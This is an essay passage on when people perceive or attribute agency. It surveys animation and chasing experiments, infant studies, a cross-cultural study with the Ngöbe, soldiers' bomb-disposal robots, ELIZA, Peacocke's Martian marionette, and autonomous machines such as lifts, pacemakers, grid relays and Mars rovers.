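Self-propelled motion is among the cues that matter most, and it makes a thing seem autonomous. Viewers of these films responded to apparent autonomy, because they could not see what was making the shapes move. The shapes had no autonomy in any of the three senses. Heider and Simmel cut theirs out of cardboard, laid them on a glass plate and moved them a short distance by hand between exposures. Tremoulet and Feldman's circle followed a path they had chosen on a computer screen.

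The films therefore show that a thing needn't be autonomous for people to see intention in it. But the door, which nobody saw as moving anything, suggests that autonomy still matters to them. Self-propelled motion is also a poor measure of operational autonomy. An observer judges within a second or two whether something outside an object set it moving, but a control system can run a plant for years without moving at all. This is one reason other researchers have varied how much a robot or an AI system really does unaided.

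People sometimes see intention in a thing even when it doesn't appear to move itself. Westfall cites a study by Gelman and Gottfried in which preschool children tended to say that an object they took to be an animal had moved itself, even though they could see a hand moving it.

### Pursuit that people miss, and pursuit that isn't there

Ratings and descriptions cannot separate what people see from what they conclude about it, so Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009), in *The Psychophysics of Chasing*, gave people a task they could fail. Participants watched a display of moving discs and looked for one disc, the "wolf", that was chasing another, the "sheep". The experimenters varied the *chasing subtlety*, the largest angle by which the wolf's heading could deviate from a direct line to the sheep. At zero, the wolf always heads straight for the sheep, and at 30 degrees it can head anywhere up to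 30 degrees to either side of that line.

When the subtlety (the largest angle by which the wolf's heading could deviate from the direct line to the sheep) was greater than 30 degrees, participants could not detect the chase, although the wolf was still pursuing the sheep. Even a wolf that heads 60 degrees away from the direct line gets closer to a stationary sheep by about half the distance it travels on a short step, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. A wolf with a subtlety of 60 degrees will therefore catch a sheep that stays where it is, but people watching will not see a chase.

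People also see chases that are not happening. Gao, McCarthy and Scholl (2010) asked participants to steer a cursor around a screen of randomly moving chevrons. When every chevron pointed at the cursor, the chevrons seemed to be hunting it, which the researchers called the "wolfpack effect". The impression disappeared when the chevrons pointed 90 degrees away from the cursor.

In one version, participants had to avoid both the chevrons and a red shape that was actually chasing them. They did best when the chevrons pointed 90 degrees away from the cursor, worse when the chevrons pointed at the red shape, and worst when they pointed at the cursor. Participants had good reason to ignore the chevrons' direction, but apparently they couldn't. Their poorer performance is better evidence than a story about lovers, which might be only a figure of speech.

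### What infants expect

Infants look longer at events they don't expect. Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and Bíró (1995) used this to test one-year-olds in *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age*, whose title comes from Dennett's theory. They repeatedly showed the infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle, until the infants lost interest. Then they removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight to the large circle, even though the straight path was new to them.

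Other infants, who had watched the small circle jump with no barrier in its way, did not look longer at the repeated jump. The difference suggests that infants in the first group understood the jump as a way of reaching the large circle, and so expected a shorter route once one was available. Those in the second group had seen a pointless jump and had no reason to expect the circle to take an efficient route.

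Gergely and Csibra later called this way of understanding action the *teleological stance*. Someone taking this stance relates a movement to a goal and to the obstacles in the way, and assumes that the movement is an efficient means to the goal. This requires less than Dennett's stance, because an infant can take the barrier into account without thinking that the circle *believes* it is there. The experiment therefore supports the idea that infants attribute goals, but not that they attribute beliefs.

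People can see a goal in an object's efficient route even when nothing shows that the object is moving itself. In *Goal Attribution without Agency Cues*, Csibra and colleagues (1999) removed the signs that the circle was propelling itself, and infants of nine and twelve months still expected it to take the efficient route.

Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) studied a different cue in *Whose Gaze Will Infants Follow?* They showed one-year-olds an unfamiliar furry object, which had a face for some infants but not for others. The object beeped and flashed its lights, for some infants in response to what they did and for others independently of it. It then turned towards one side of the room.

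Infants tended to look in the same direction as the object if it had a face, if it had responded to them, or both, but not otherwise. They thus treated a faceless object as something that can look, simply because it had taken turns with them. In this case agency depends on how the thing has behaved towards the observer. Two infants who watched the same object do the same things could reasonably react differently if it had responded to only one of them.

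### What the observer brings

Observers also differ. Szego (2009), in *An Investigation into the Motion Cues Eliciting a Perception of Animacy*, found that readers of English judge an object moving from left to right to be faster and more alive than one moving from right to left. Westfall reports that autistic children are less likely than others to describe a square that moves like an inchworm as if it were alive. In another study he cites, autistic children took longer to learn to pick out self-moving objects, but did as well as other children after practice.

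*On Seeing Human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes that three factors affect when people attribute human characteristics, including intentions, to things that are not human. *Elicited agent knowledge* is what people know about humans, especially themselves. It comes to mind easily because people have so much of it, and more easily when a thing looks or moves like a person. *Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings well enough to deal with them. *Sociality motivation* is the wish for company, which should make lonely people more likely to see a machine or a pet as a companion.

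Only elicited agent knowledge depends much on what the thing is like. Effectance and sociality depend on the observer's situation, so the theory predicts that the same device will seem more like an agent to someone who urgently needs to predict its behavior, or who has nobody to talk to. The theory was intended to explain what people attribute to things, and it doesn't cover whether they are right.

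*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz and colleagues, 2010) tested whether effectance, the motivation to understand and predict one's surroundings, leads people to see minds in things. People whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say the computer had a mind of its own. That finding is only a correlation, but in an experiment, people also credited gadgets with more mind when the gadgets were described as unpredictable rather than predictable. Offering people a reward for predicting what a thing would do had a similar effect. In a final study, people who had thought of something in human terms felt they understood it better and could predict it more easily.

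This finding seems to conflict with the experiments on infants, who attributed a goal to a circle because it moved in a sensible way, but the two are compatible if people turn to goals when they cannot predict a thing from its mechanism. A circle's jump is hard to explain physically but easy to understand as an attempt to get somewhere. A faulty computer, however, may make no more sense as an agent than as a machine. A user may feel that she can predict it by treating it as an agent, but Dennett's test requires the predictions to succeed. If she thinks that her computer crashes out of spite, she is treating it as an agent even though the intentional stance probably does not help her predict it.

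Unpredictability is also different from autonomy. Based on these results, people are more likely to attribute a mind to a computer that keeps crashing than to one that works, even though the crashing computer needs more human attention.

### Planning and feeling

People see minds as differing in kind and degree, not as simply present or absent. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reports about 2,400 completed online surveys in which people compared pairs drawn from thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, a robot and God. Respondents said which character in each pair was more capable. The surveys covered eighteen mental capacities, such as feeling pain and exercising self-control. Two dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation in the answers. *Experience* covers hunger, fear, pain and other feelings. *Agency*, in the survey's narrow sense,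 covers self-control, planning, memory, thought and the ability to tell right from wrong.

The baby scored high on experience and low on agency, and God scored the reverse. The robot scored in the middle on agency and very low on experience. Respondents thought that characters with more agency deserved more punishment for doing wrong, and they were more reluctant to harm characters with more experience. So someone can hold a machine responsible for what it does without thinking that it can suffer.

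The survey measures "agency" by capacities such as planning and self-control, so the term is narrower than the ability to act. A baby reaching for a toy is acting, but it scores low on both. The respondents judged short descriptions of characters, most of whom they had never met, so the results reflect considered opinion more than what people perceive when they watch something move.

### What the Ngöbe count as an agent

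Nearly all the people in these studies came from Western countries. *Grounding principles for inferring agency* (ojalehto, Medin and García, 2017) adapted the survey for interviews with students at an American university and adults from the Ngöbe, an indigenous people in Panama. Participants looked at photographs and said which of the things in them were capable of mental states such as fear, hunger and memory. In the larger of the two experiments, 24 Ngöbe and 35 students judged six of these capacities. The table gives the average share of the capacities that each group attributed to each kind of thing.

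| Kind of thing | Ngöbe | US students |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95% | 99% |
| Animals | 98% | 98% |
| Plants | 70% | 39% |
| Sun, ocean, rocks | 31% | 4% |
| Robot, computer | 15% | 24% |
| Tote bag | 7% | 0% |

The Ngöbe credited the robot and the computer with less than the students did, so they were not simply more generous. That difference was only just significant, and in a smaller experiment with eleven people in each group, no such difference had appeared in how often people included machines. The differences for plants and for the sun, ocean and rocks were much larger and appeared in both experiments. The interview language does not seem to explain them, because eleven bilingual students who answered in Spanish, as the Ngöbe did, gave much the same answers as the other students.

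People's explanations suggest why the groups differ. The students talked more about consciousness and compared other things with humans, while the Ngöbe talked more about interactions and behaviour directed at something. When asked whether a dog can communicate, many Ngöbe thought barking was enough, but students often wanted to know whether the dog *meant* to send a message. One Ngöbe participant said that the sun "has the thought to light the world".

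ojalehto and colleagues conclude that the students regard agency as a matter of what goes on inside an individual, and the Ngöbe as a capacity to interact with other things. They call the second view "relational", but it is not a relational definition of the kind that makes agency depend on an observer. On the Ngöbe view as they describe it, a plant that turns towards the light is interacting with the sun whether or not anyone is watching or interpreting it.

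The researchers tested their interpretation by asking half of each group about capacities in relation to something else, for example whether a thing can feel hunger *for food or nutrients* rather than whether it can feel hunger. The share of capacities that the Ngöbe attributed rose from 46 to 60 per cent, while the students' answers did not change reliably. This supports the interpretation, though not conclusively. Only twelve Ngöbe answered each version, and the new wording also made them more willing to attribute capacities to a tote bag, which hardly interacts with anything. The groups also differed in age, schooling and way of life, so the study cannot show which part of Ngöbe culture matters.

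The disagreement may arise only after people have noticed an agent. ojalehto and colleagues accept that people everywhere may respond to the same basic cues, such as goal-directed movement, and say they studied what people infer after detecting agency. A Ngöbe farmer and a Chicago student could both see one disc chasing another and still disagree about whether the sun is an agent.

### Seen or inferred

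Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether the impression of agency is part of vision, like the impression of colour, or a conclusion that people draw very quickly from what they see. Some hold that people see only shapes and movements, and then infer that a mental state caused the movements. Westfall argues that people literally see agents and their behaviour.

Westfall relies on how quickly the impression forms and how hard it is to dispel. In one experiment, people looked at two photographs, one of which contained an animal, and their eye movements favoured the animal after about 120 milliseconds. In another, people took 160 to 200 milliseconds on average to look at a diamond of a different colour, and nobody doubts that we see colour. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first figure is the earliest time at which eye movements favoured the animal and the second is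 an average. The wolfpack effect is better evidence. Westfall reports that the chevrons still seem to hunt him when he tries to see them as lifeless, just as an optical illusion persists when people know how it works.

One objection is that vision might detect only some pattern that agents tend to produce, such as many shapes pointing the same way. Westfall replies that the patterns that trigger the impression have little in common, and that tracking them would be useful only for detecting agents. His reply assumes that what a visual state represents depends on what it is useful for. Several leading theories of mental representation share this assumption, but he acknowledges that others do not.

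Someone can see an agent without seeing what it intends. Grace Helton (2017) argues that because an intention is part of an action, and this is easy to grasp, anyone who sees the action also sees the intention, just as anyone who sees azure sees blue. Westfall doubts that there is a principled way to say how easy the connection must be to grasp. In his view, vision picks out candidates and people work out their mental states afterwards, though he leaves open whether people can also see intentions.

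Heider and Simmel's results fit this division of labour quite well. They wrote that we "cannot read off the motivation from the movements themselves", because the disc may enter the house to hide or because it was pushed, depending on what else happens. They called all this perception, but they used the word for any cognitive response to what the senses take in, so their terminology does not favour either side. Later measures do not all reflect a single process either. In *Implied object direction from eye location enhances animacy ratings*, the direction a triangle seemed to be looking affected how alive people rated it but not how well they detected a chase.

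People probably see that something is acting and at least partly infer what its goal is. Neither seeing agency nor inferring it makes agency depend on the observer. If people can see agents, they can also seem to see one where there is none. Westfall accepts this, and says that if insects are not agents, the impression of agency they give us is an illusion.

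## Systems with little autonomy that people treat as agents

Researchers in artificial intelligence usually assume that an agent works without constant human guidance. In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) thought this was perhaps the only thing that everyone in the field meant by the word, and Bent cites a 1999 textbook that says researchers generally agreed on nothing else. Shoham's own definition leaves autonomy out: an agent is anything whose state someone views as consisting of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments, so agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer". It can include things that do nothing until a person acts on them.

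### A cooperative light switch

Shoham's example is a light switch, which one can describe as a very cooperative agent that is free to pass current whenever it likes and does so exactly when it believes we want it to. Flicking the switch is our way of telling it what we want. Shoham finds this description perfectly coherent but thinks that it "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism well enough to describe it more simply. Someone who knows that the switch closes a circuit can make all the same predictions and can also predict what will happen when the contacts corrode, whereas someone who treats the switch as an agent would have to invent a reason for it to stop cooperating.

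Shoham sets conditions for applying a mental term to a machine. There must be a precise theory of what the term means, roughly in line with ordinary usage, and someone must show that the machine fits the theory. The theory must also help people analyse or design the machine, which it does not do for the light switch.

His example of success comes from computer networks. Engineers found themselves reasoning that one processor would not send its next message because it knew that another processor didn't yet know the network was working again. They defined "knows" exactly, so that a processor knows a fact if that fact holds in every possible state of the whole network that is compatible with the processor's own state. They could have restated all their reasoning without the word, but the statements would have been too complex to follow.

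None of these conditions concerns how long a machine can run without a person, so the light switch example shows that a relational definition can allow for an agent with no autonomy. People who want light just press the switch, so the example is not evidence that anyone treats a light switch as an agent.

### Robots that soldiers steer

Bomb-disposal robots are a better test, because some soldiers talk to them. Carpenter calls the robots semi-autonomous, but soldiers drive them by remote control, and Sandry, in *Re-evaluating the form and communication of social robots*, notes that humans almost always control them. One team that slept in its truck named its robot Danielle, so that the youngest soldier would have "a woman to cuddle with". Another soldier called his robot Fido and said he took care of it as well as he did his team members. Carpenter's interviewees did not talk this way about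 their other everyday tools.

Some of them also grieved for robots, at least mildly. One felt "a sense of loss" when something happened to a robot, though nothing close to what he would feel if a friend were wounded. University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers, robots share a bond, researcher says* quotes an anonymous Reddit comment, according to which soldiers at Taji, in Iraq, awarded a lost robot two medals and gave it a funeral with a 21-gun salute. That story did not come from Carpenter's interviews, and an anonymous comment is poor evidence that the funeral took place.

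People can be attached to a thing without treating it as an agent. They grieve for a house that has burned down without supposing that the house ever acted. Naming a thing does not make it an agent either, since people also name boats and storms. In a later book, Carpenter reports that the operators themselves explained the robots' human or animal traits partly by loneliness, boredom and humour. A lonely soldier can enjoy a robot's company without thinking that it has goals.

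The sergeant who coaxed his robot addressed it, which is one way of treating it as an agent. But the interviews contain little evidence that anyone predicted a robot's behavior from its goals, probably because the operator already knows where he wants it to go. People tended to blame the operator. After a bomb destroyed one robot, a sign appeared at the base with the operator's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" The joke depends on everyone knowing who had sent the robot there. According to University of Washington Magazine, operators can also feel responsible when a robot fails because they can see it as an extension of themselves.

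Another soldier told Carpenter that the most common feeling towards the robots was anger. His robot would sometimes lose its radio link, leaving the operator without control, and start spinning in circles. Anger is closer to blame than grief is, but he described the spinning as a fault that "just happens to robots occasionally", not as something the robot had done on purpose. A different interviewee thought that people attribute some humanity to a robot partly because they see it moving "on its own or seemingly on its own". Apparent autonomy may therefore matter even to soldiers who know that someone is steering.

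The soldiers' affection also had little effect on what they did. They said danger to a robot did not change their decisions, and one explained that they used robots "because they're expendable". These robots are a real but weak example of people treating a system as an agent. Some soldiers talk to them, but the stories are striking mostly because the soldiers are attached to the robots.

### Robots with hidden operators, and puppets

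In a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, a hidden researcher controls what a robot says and does, while the participant thinks the robot is working by itself. Such a robot has very little autonomy but seems to have a lot.

Peter Kahn and colleagues used this method in 2012 to test whether people would hold a robot morally accountable for harm. Forty students each spent about fifteen minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. At the end, Robovie misjudged the student's performance in a game, which cost the student a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65 per cent of the students held Robovie accountable to some degree. They blamed it less than they would have blamed a person, but more than they would a vending machine.

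Robovie is a much clearer case than the bomb-disposal robots, because the students held it answerable for something it appeared to have done and had not spent months with it. But they didn't know that a hidden operator was controlling it, and might well have blamed the operator instead if they had. The experiment shows only that people will blame a robot that seems autonomous but isn't.

People can treat puppets as agents without making this kind of mistake. In Japanese *bunraku* theatre, three puppeteers work each main puppet in full view of the audience, who can still see the puppet as wanting and fearing things. Children at a Punch and Judy show explain the puppets' movements by goals, as people do with moving shapes in a film, and also speak to the puppets, shouting to warn Mr Punch about the crocodile.

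Most of this is pretence, however, and it rarely extends to blame. If a ventriloquist's dummy insults a woman in the front row, she may answer the dummy, but if she is really offended she will complain to the ventriloquist. Puppets show that people can ascribe goals to a thing while watching someone else move it, but they are poor examples of things that people still treat as agents on reflection.

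### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a program called ELIZA that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns a patient's remarks into questions. The program looked for keywords in the user's sentence, split the sentence around them and fitted the pieces into a ready-made reply. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark. Nobody steered ELIZA, but it only replied when someone typed to it.

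Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He also explained why the role of therapist suited it so well. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum thought that ELIZA's users made the same assumption. If so, they were explaining its replies by attributing a goal to it, even though they could not see anything move.

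Weizenbaum's most famous story about ELIZA is less convincing evidence that people treated the program as an agent. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after she had exchanged only a few remarks with it. She may have felt that she was confiding in someone, but people also like to be alone when they write in a diary, and they don't think of the diary as an agent. The fact that she typed to ELIZA is weak evidence too, because there was no other way to use it. The story would need to show that she expected the program to understand her.

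When Weizenbaum suggested recording people's conversations with ELIZA, they accused him of wanting to spy on them. He does not describe anyone blaming the program. ELIZA is therefore a case of people explaining a system's behavior by its goals and addressing it, but not holding it answerable.

### The person at the controls

One objection to several of these examples is that the real agent is the person at the controls. A soldier's beliefs and desires cause his robot to turn left, and if it hits a tripwire, his commander will ask him to explain. Many soldiers would agree. One told Carpenter that a robot was "just an extension of my hands". In *The Professor of Robot Love*, an interview from the Center for the Study of the Drone, Carpenter compares the way an operator puts a sense of self into a robot to the way a player identifies with a video game character.

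This objection can be defended without assuming anything about what real beliefs are. On an ordinary day, the robot's path fits a desire to reach the bomb, whether we ascribe that desire to the robot or to the soldier. But only someone who ascribes it to the soldier can predict that the robot will stop when he is called away, or that it will move differently when a colleague takes over. Some of Carpenter's interviewees said they could recognise an operator from the way a robot moved. The soldier's aims explain more than the robot's supposed aims do, so he is the better candidate even by the standard of successful prediction.

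Hidden operators complicate the objection. The person controlling Robovie knew how well the student had really done. If a student explained the unfair result by saying that Robovie believed she had done badly, she was ascribing to Robovie a belief that the operator did not have. The operator controlled the robot, but he was playing a character, and the beliefs that made sense of the robot's behaviour belonged to that character.

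The objection does not apply to ELIZA, because nobody chose its replies during the conversation. *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines* (Cameron, 2013) discusses two cases in which someone does. A two-way radio produces sensible conversation only because someone at the other end hears each remark and thinks of an answer. In *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano whispers poetic lines for Christian to repeat to Roxane, so the talent she admires is Cyrano's. Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA's replies in advance, without hearing the conversation. He had no thoughts about any particular user's boat ride, so he cannot have been the one asking about it. Anyone who denies that ELIZA was an agent must point to something about the program itself, such as its failure to meet Bent's requirement that an agent pursue goals over several steps.

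### Peacocke's Martian marionette

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke devised a harder case, which Cameron examines at length. Peacocke imagines a living human body without a brain, whose nerves connect by radio to a computer on Mars. The computer's Martian designers have given it a vast number of rules about what a typical human would do with any past history and present stimulation. The body therefore behaves as a person would in any situation, and anyone who met it could predict what it would do by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Peacocke called it "just a Martian marionette" and thought it had no beliefs or desires.

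In Peacocke's example, a computer on Mars controls a body. The Martians designed the computer, but none of them decides what the body will do next. Peacocke denied that even the body and the computer together had beliefs, because the computer's states are not related to each other in the way that we take a person's experiences, memories and intentions to be. On his view, the body is controlled like a puppet, but no agent chooses its movements, so a controller need not be an agent.

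In *Interpretivism*, Byrne gives a reason why whether the body has beliefs should not depend on who is at the other end of the radio. If it did, an observer would first have to find out whether the Martians had beliefs. But the Martians might themselves be marionettes of the Venusians, who might be marionettes of the Plutonians, and the observer might never reach an answer. Byrne also thinks that the Martians and the distance are misleading details. He argues that our opinion of the body's mental life should not change if someone shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it inside the body's skull, making the controller part of the thing it controlled.

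Dennett took the agent to be the body and the computer together. Cameron reports that he argued in 2009 that if the computer controls only this body, the body belongs to a person whose brain is in an unusual place. If a single program coordinates several bodies, the program is the agent and the bodies are its puppets. This would not apply to a computer that merely housed a separate, independent "brain" for each body.

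Cameron agrees that the marionette thinks, but she finds Dennett's argument inadequate because it ignores Peacocke's main objection. Peacocke accepted that a brain could think while connected to its body by radio, but he objected to how this computer generates behaviour. Cameron replies that the marionette would not be aware of how the computer works, just as people are not aware of most of what happens in their brains, so the computer's workings need not resemble a train of thought. She suspects that those who share Peacocke's intuition are picturing someone who consciously looks up what to do and might not mean what the body says.

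This plausibly explains where the intuition comes from, but it does not show that the intuition is false. Someone could understand that the marionette isn't consulting a list and still think that belief requires a certain kind of inner organisation. Block's lookup-table machine raises the same problem, and Peacocke's example does not resolve it.

Dennett's reply also gives little reason to count the bomb-disposal robot as an agent. The soldier already has a body, and the robot has no aims apart from his. If we count them as a single system, the robot is just the soldier's long mechanical arm, not an agent itself.

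### When the answer depends on the question

One could instead say that what counts as the agent depends on what one wants to explain. This fits Shoham's definition, on which being an agent depends on how someone chooses to analyse a thing, and Dennett's original definition of an intentional system in terms of explanation and prediction. A bystander who wants to keep out of the robot's way can treat it as trying to reach a parked car. An officer investigating why the disposal went wrong needs to know what the soldier saw on his screen. A technician who wants to know why the robot spun in circles should look at the radio link, and doesn't need to treat anything as an agent.

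This describes well how people choose between explanations, but it does not follow that the explanations are equally good accounts of who acted. The bystander's explanation works because the soldier wants the robot to reach the car. If he changes his mind, the robot will turn round, and she will have to mention him to explain why. The officer asks about the soldier because he is interested in responsibility, but that interest is not what makes the soldier the one who steered. With Peacocke's marionette, nobody else's present aims explain what the body does. The whole system is then the best candidate for the agent, and whether it is one depends on what is required to have beliefs and desires.

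*Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) distinguishes the status people attribute to an AI system from the status it really has, and recommends that psychologists study the first and leave the second open. The examples in this section are much stronger evidence about attribution than about real status. Kahn's students blamed a robot that someone else was controlling, which refutes the claim that people treat only autonomous systems as agents. However, the robot seemed autonomous, so the example does not show that autonomy makes no difference to them. When people knew that someone else was in control, as with puppets and bomb-disposal robots, much of what they did was pretence, humour or affection.

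None of the examples settles whether a system with little autonomy can really be an agent. For the steered robots and the puppets, the person at the controls is a better candidate for the agent. There is no such person for the light switch and ELIZA, but they do badly on Dennett's test because anyone who knows their mechanisms can predict them without mentioning beliefs or desires. Peacocke's marionette does very well on Dennett's test, but if the computer counts as part of the marionette, the whole system can run without an operator and does not lack autonomy. For those who accept the test, the chess computer that waits for its opponent before every move is a better example of an agent with little autonomy.

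## Autonomous systems that people do not treat as agents

Many machines work for years without an operator, yet people regard them as equipment. This suggests that autonomy is not enough to make people treat something as an agent. Whether autonomy is enough to make something an agent is a separate question, and the answer may differ between the three senses of autonomy.

### Lifts

The automatic lift dates from about 1900, and the public hated it. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* (Henn, 2015) describes how people would walk in, look around, step back out and ask where the operator was. They could see that nobody was driving, but they didn't conclude that the lift was driving itself and could be trusted to do so. In 1945 a strike by New York's lift operators kept one and a half million office workers from work, and building owners demanded a change. Manufacturers then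 won riders over with a red stop button, advertisements showing children and grandmothers, and a recorded voice.

A recording of a radio announcer briefly made one lift seem like an agent. Westinghouse demonstrated the lift in 1954 in a New York building, where it was the only one of ten automatic lifts that talked. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a *New Yorker* reporter who heard irritation in the lift's buzzer and "well-bred impatience" in its request to press a button. When the voice said to release the door, the reporter did so at once. Elevator World doubts that the voice really sounded impatient. The reporter was joking, but the joke relied on the voice, which did not make the lift any more autonomous. Many lifts still announce their floors, but hardly anyone hears impatience in them now.

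Passengers have to choose where a lift goes. A late passenger may mutter at a slow lift, but if it gets stuck she will complain to the building's manager.

### Pacemakers and defibrillators

A pacemaker works without anyone pressing a button. NHLBI's *Pacemakers How They Work*, a guide from the US government's heart institute, describes electrodes that sense the heartbeat and deliver electrical pulses when it is too slow. Doctors commonly set a minimum of 50 to 60 beats a minute, according to The Conversation's *How do pacemakers and defibrillators work*. At 60, the device sends a pulse whenever one second passes without a heartbeat. Modern pacemakers can also raise the minimum rate when they detect that the patient is moving.

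Oliveira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of patients' perception*, interviewed 76 pacemaker patients at a Brazilian hospital, who had had their implants for an average of nine years. Thirty-eight per cent said they never thought about the device, and it is hard to treat a device as an agent without ever thinking about it. Another 32 per cent thought about it every day, but people can do that because they worry about the battery, for example, without supposing that the device has goals. The interviewers did not ask whether patients saw the device as an agent, so this is only indirect evidence.

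Implanted defibrillators are a harder case, because they give the heart a strong shock when they detect a dangerous rhythm, and sometimes when there isn't one. *Living with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and an implantable defibrillator* (Magnusson, Jonsson and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 26 Swedish patients, who often had nicknames for the device. One was "a friend of mine", but others were "the fire extinguisher" and "life insurance". After a shock, one woman concluded that the device "actually works", which is how people talk about equipment.

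*The Life Experience of Patients*, a synthesis of eighteen studies of implanted heart devices, found that some patients felt the device was part of their own body, while others felt it was a foreign body that had invaded them. Patients who regard a pacemaker as part of themselves don't treat it as a separate agent that they could talk to or blame.

### Protective relays on the power grid

Power grids contain relays that measure quantities such as voltage and disconnect equipment when a reading passes a set limit. They have to work without people because faults develop too quickly for an operator to respond.

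In the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, three major losses of generation within twenty seconds removed about 2,000 megawatts, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. As generators dropped out, the voltage rose further, which disconnected more of them. Two seconds after the third loss, the peninsula fell out of step with the rest of the European grid. Operators had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by hand and there wasn't time.

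Automatic devices therefore disconnected power stations while people could do little to stop them. The investigators still treated the devices as equipment. They found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid, and they left questions of liability to the national authorities. Engineers looking for faults to correct would naturally take the design stance, so their report is weak evidence of how the public saw the blackout. But regulators also hold people responsible for how relays behave. In *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2010), the US energy regulator, FERC, approved a rule that requires owners to set their relays to detect faults reliably without interfering with the operators' work.

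### Ratings of a robot vacuum cleaner

A survey gives more direct evidence of how people regard an unattended machine. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people in the United States to each rate half of a set of 26 things, based on short descriptions and pictures. Fourteen were AI systems, and the rest ranged from a rock to an adult human. "Agency" again meant only planning and self-control. Participants rated every AI system below an ant in agency, and they put the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, among the lowest of the AI systems.

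Participants also rated how wrong it would be for each thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Roomba scored 23, the lowest of the AI systems, and a Tesla self-driving car scored 55, the highest. Yet the Roomba was described as cleaning without human help, and the car as driving with human supervision. Participants may have been thinking of the damage a car can do.

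Autonomy may still affect how much agency people attribute to a system. Participants had read that a four-legged industrial robot and a program called AgentGPT could work autonomously, and they rated both somewhat higher in agency than the Roomba. They also rated the Roomba above a hard drive, so they did not regard it as completely inert.

### What is "up to" a Mars rover

Some writers deny that such machines are agents, regardless of how people treat them. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems (2023)* describes many factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, because they work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. This reasoning uses a property definition of agency, since it depends on facts about the robots themselves.

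Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, similarly conclude that the Mars rover and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, are not agents. They define an agent as something that things can be "up to", an idea they take from the philosopher Helen Steward. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. The rover and AlphaFold do impressive things by themselves, but humans prescribe what they do, so it is not up to the rover whether to explore or up to AlphaFold whether to predict the shapes of proteins.

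Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil distinguish four kinds of autonomy. A *self-driven* system can keep working without human feedback, which is close to operational autonomy. A *self-regulating* system keeps itself alive. A system is *authentic* if its behavior depends on its individual experience and learning, and *self-governing* if it follows rules it made itself. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require authenticity for agency, and they expect an agent to develop new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that has learned to crack food open with a stone may begin trying to open every hard object it finds. A robotic laboratory that designs its own experiments and learns from the results is self-driven, but it is not an agent on this account because humans prescribe its task. A single-celled organism is not an agent either, because its responses seem to depend on its kind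 and not on its own history.

AlphaFold is a poor example of operational autonomy, because it predicts a structure only when someone requests one. The rover is a better example, though people on Earth choose its tasks. NASA's newer rovers can choose their own routes around rocks, so Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil overstate the case when they add that *how* the rover explores isn't up to it. A rover does not develop new goals from where it has been, which matters more to their argument.

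The rover is also a poor example of a machine that people do not treat as an agent. When NASA ended the Opportunity rover's mission in 2019, many people mourned it online as if it were a brave explorer. If van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are right, those people treated an autonomous machine as an agent when it wasn't one.

### Tornadoes, flames and taking sides

Lifts and pacemakers do not rebuild themselves, so they cannot illustrate organisational closure. In *Agency is Distinct from Autonomy*, Cummins (2014) instead uses tornadoes and flames, which he calls "merely" autonomous. The heat of a candle flame melts and vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour produces more heat. This keeps the flame going, but few people think it is trying to stay alight. Cummins suggests that a Mexican wave can also have this sort of autonomy.

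A flame may not have organisational closure, since it doesn't make its own wick or wax as a cell makes its own membrane. A plant is a safer example. It builds and repairs itself, yet the American students ojalehto and colleagues interviewed, unlike the Ngöbe, were reluctant to credit plants with mental capacities.

*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry (2023)* likewise treats self-maintenance as necessary but not sufficient for natural agency. An organism must also deal selectively with its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it tells nutrients from toxins and swims towards food.

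Cummins attributes the difference to what the observer does. To ascribe autonomy, an observer checks whether a set of processes sustain one another and works out what would keep them going or stop them. The observer can do this with detachment, as a meteorologist studies a storm. To ascribe agency, the observer must also regard some events as good or bad for the system. In doing so, Cummins writes, "we take sides, and express a degree of empathy, however slight".

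Cummins applies this to the bacterium. In the usual simplified account, it has a sensor for glucose and two ways of moving, one directed and one not, and the chance that it switches between them depends on how the glucose level is changing. An engineer could have designed the same mechanism, and Cummins finds nothing in it that justifies talking about agency. In his view, scientists see agency when they adopt the bacterium's point of view, from which glucose is good because the cell needs it to survive. He draws on an argument, which he traces to the philosopher Hans Jonas, that people can recognise striving in other living things because they strive themselves.

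People can side with a group in this way, as well as with a single body. In doubles tennis, Cummins can regard a pair of players as an agent, but not all four players together. This fits his thesis well, since a spectator can want what one pair wants, but the four players have no common side in the match.

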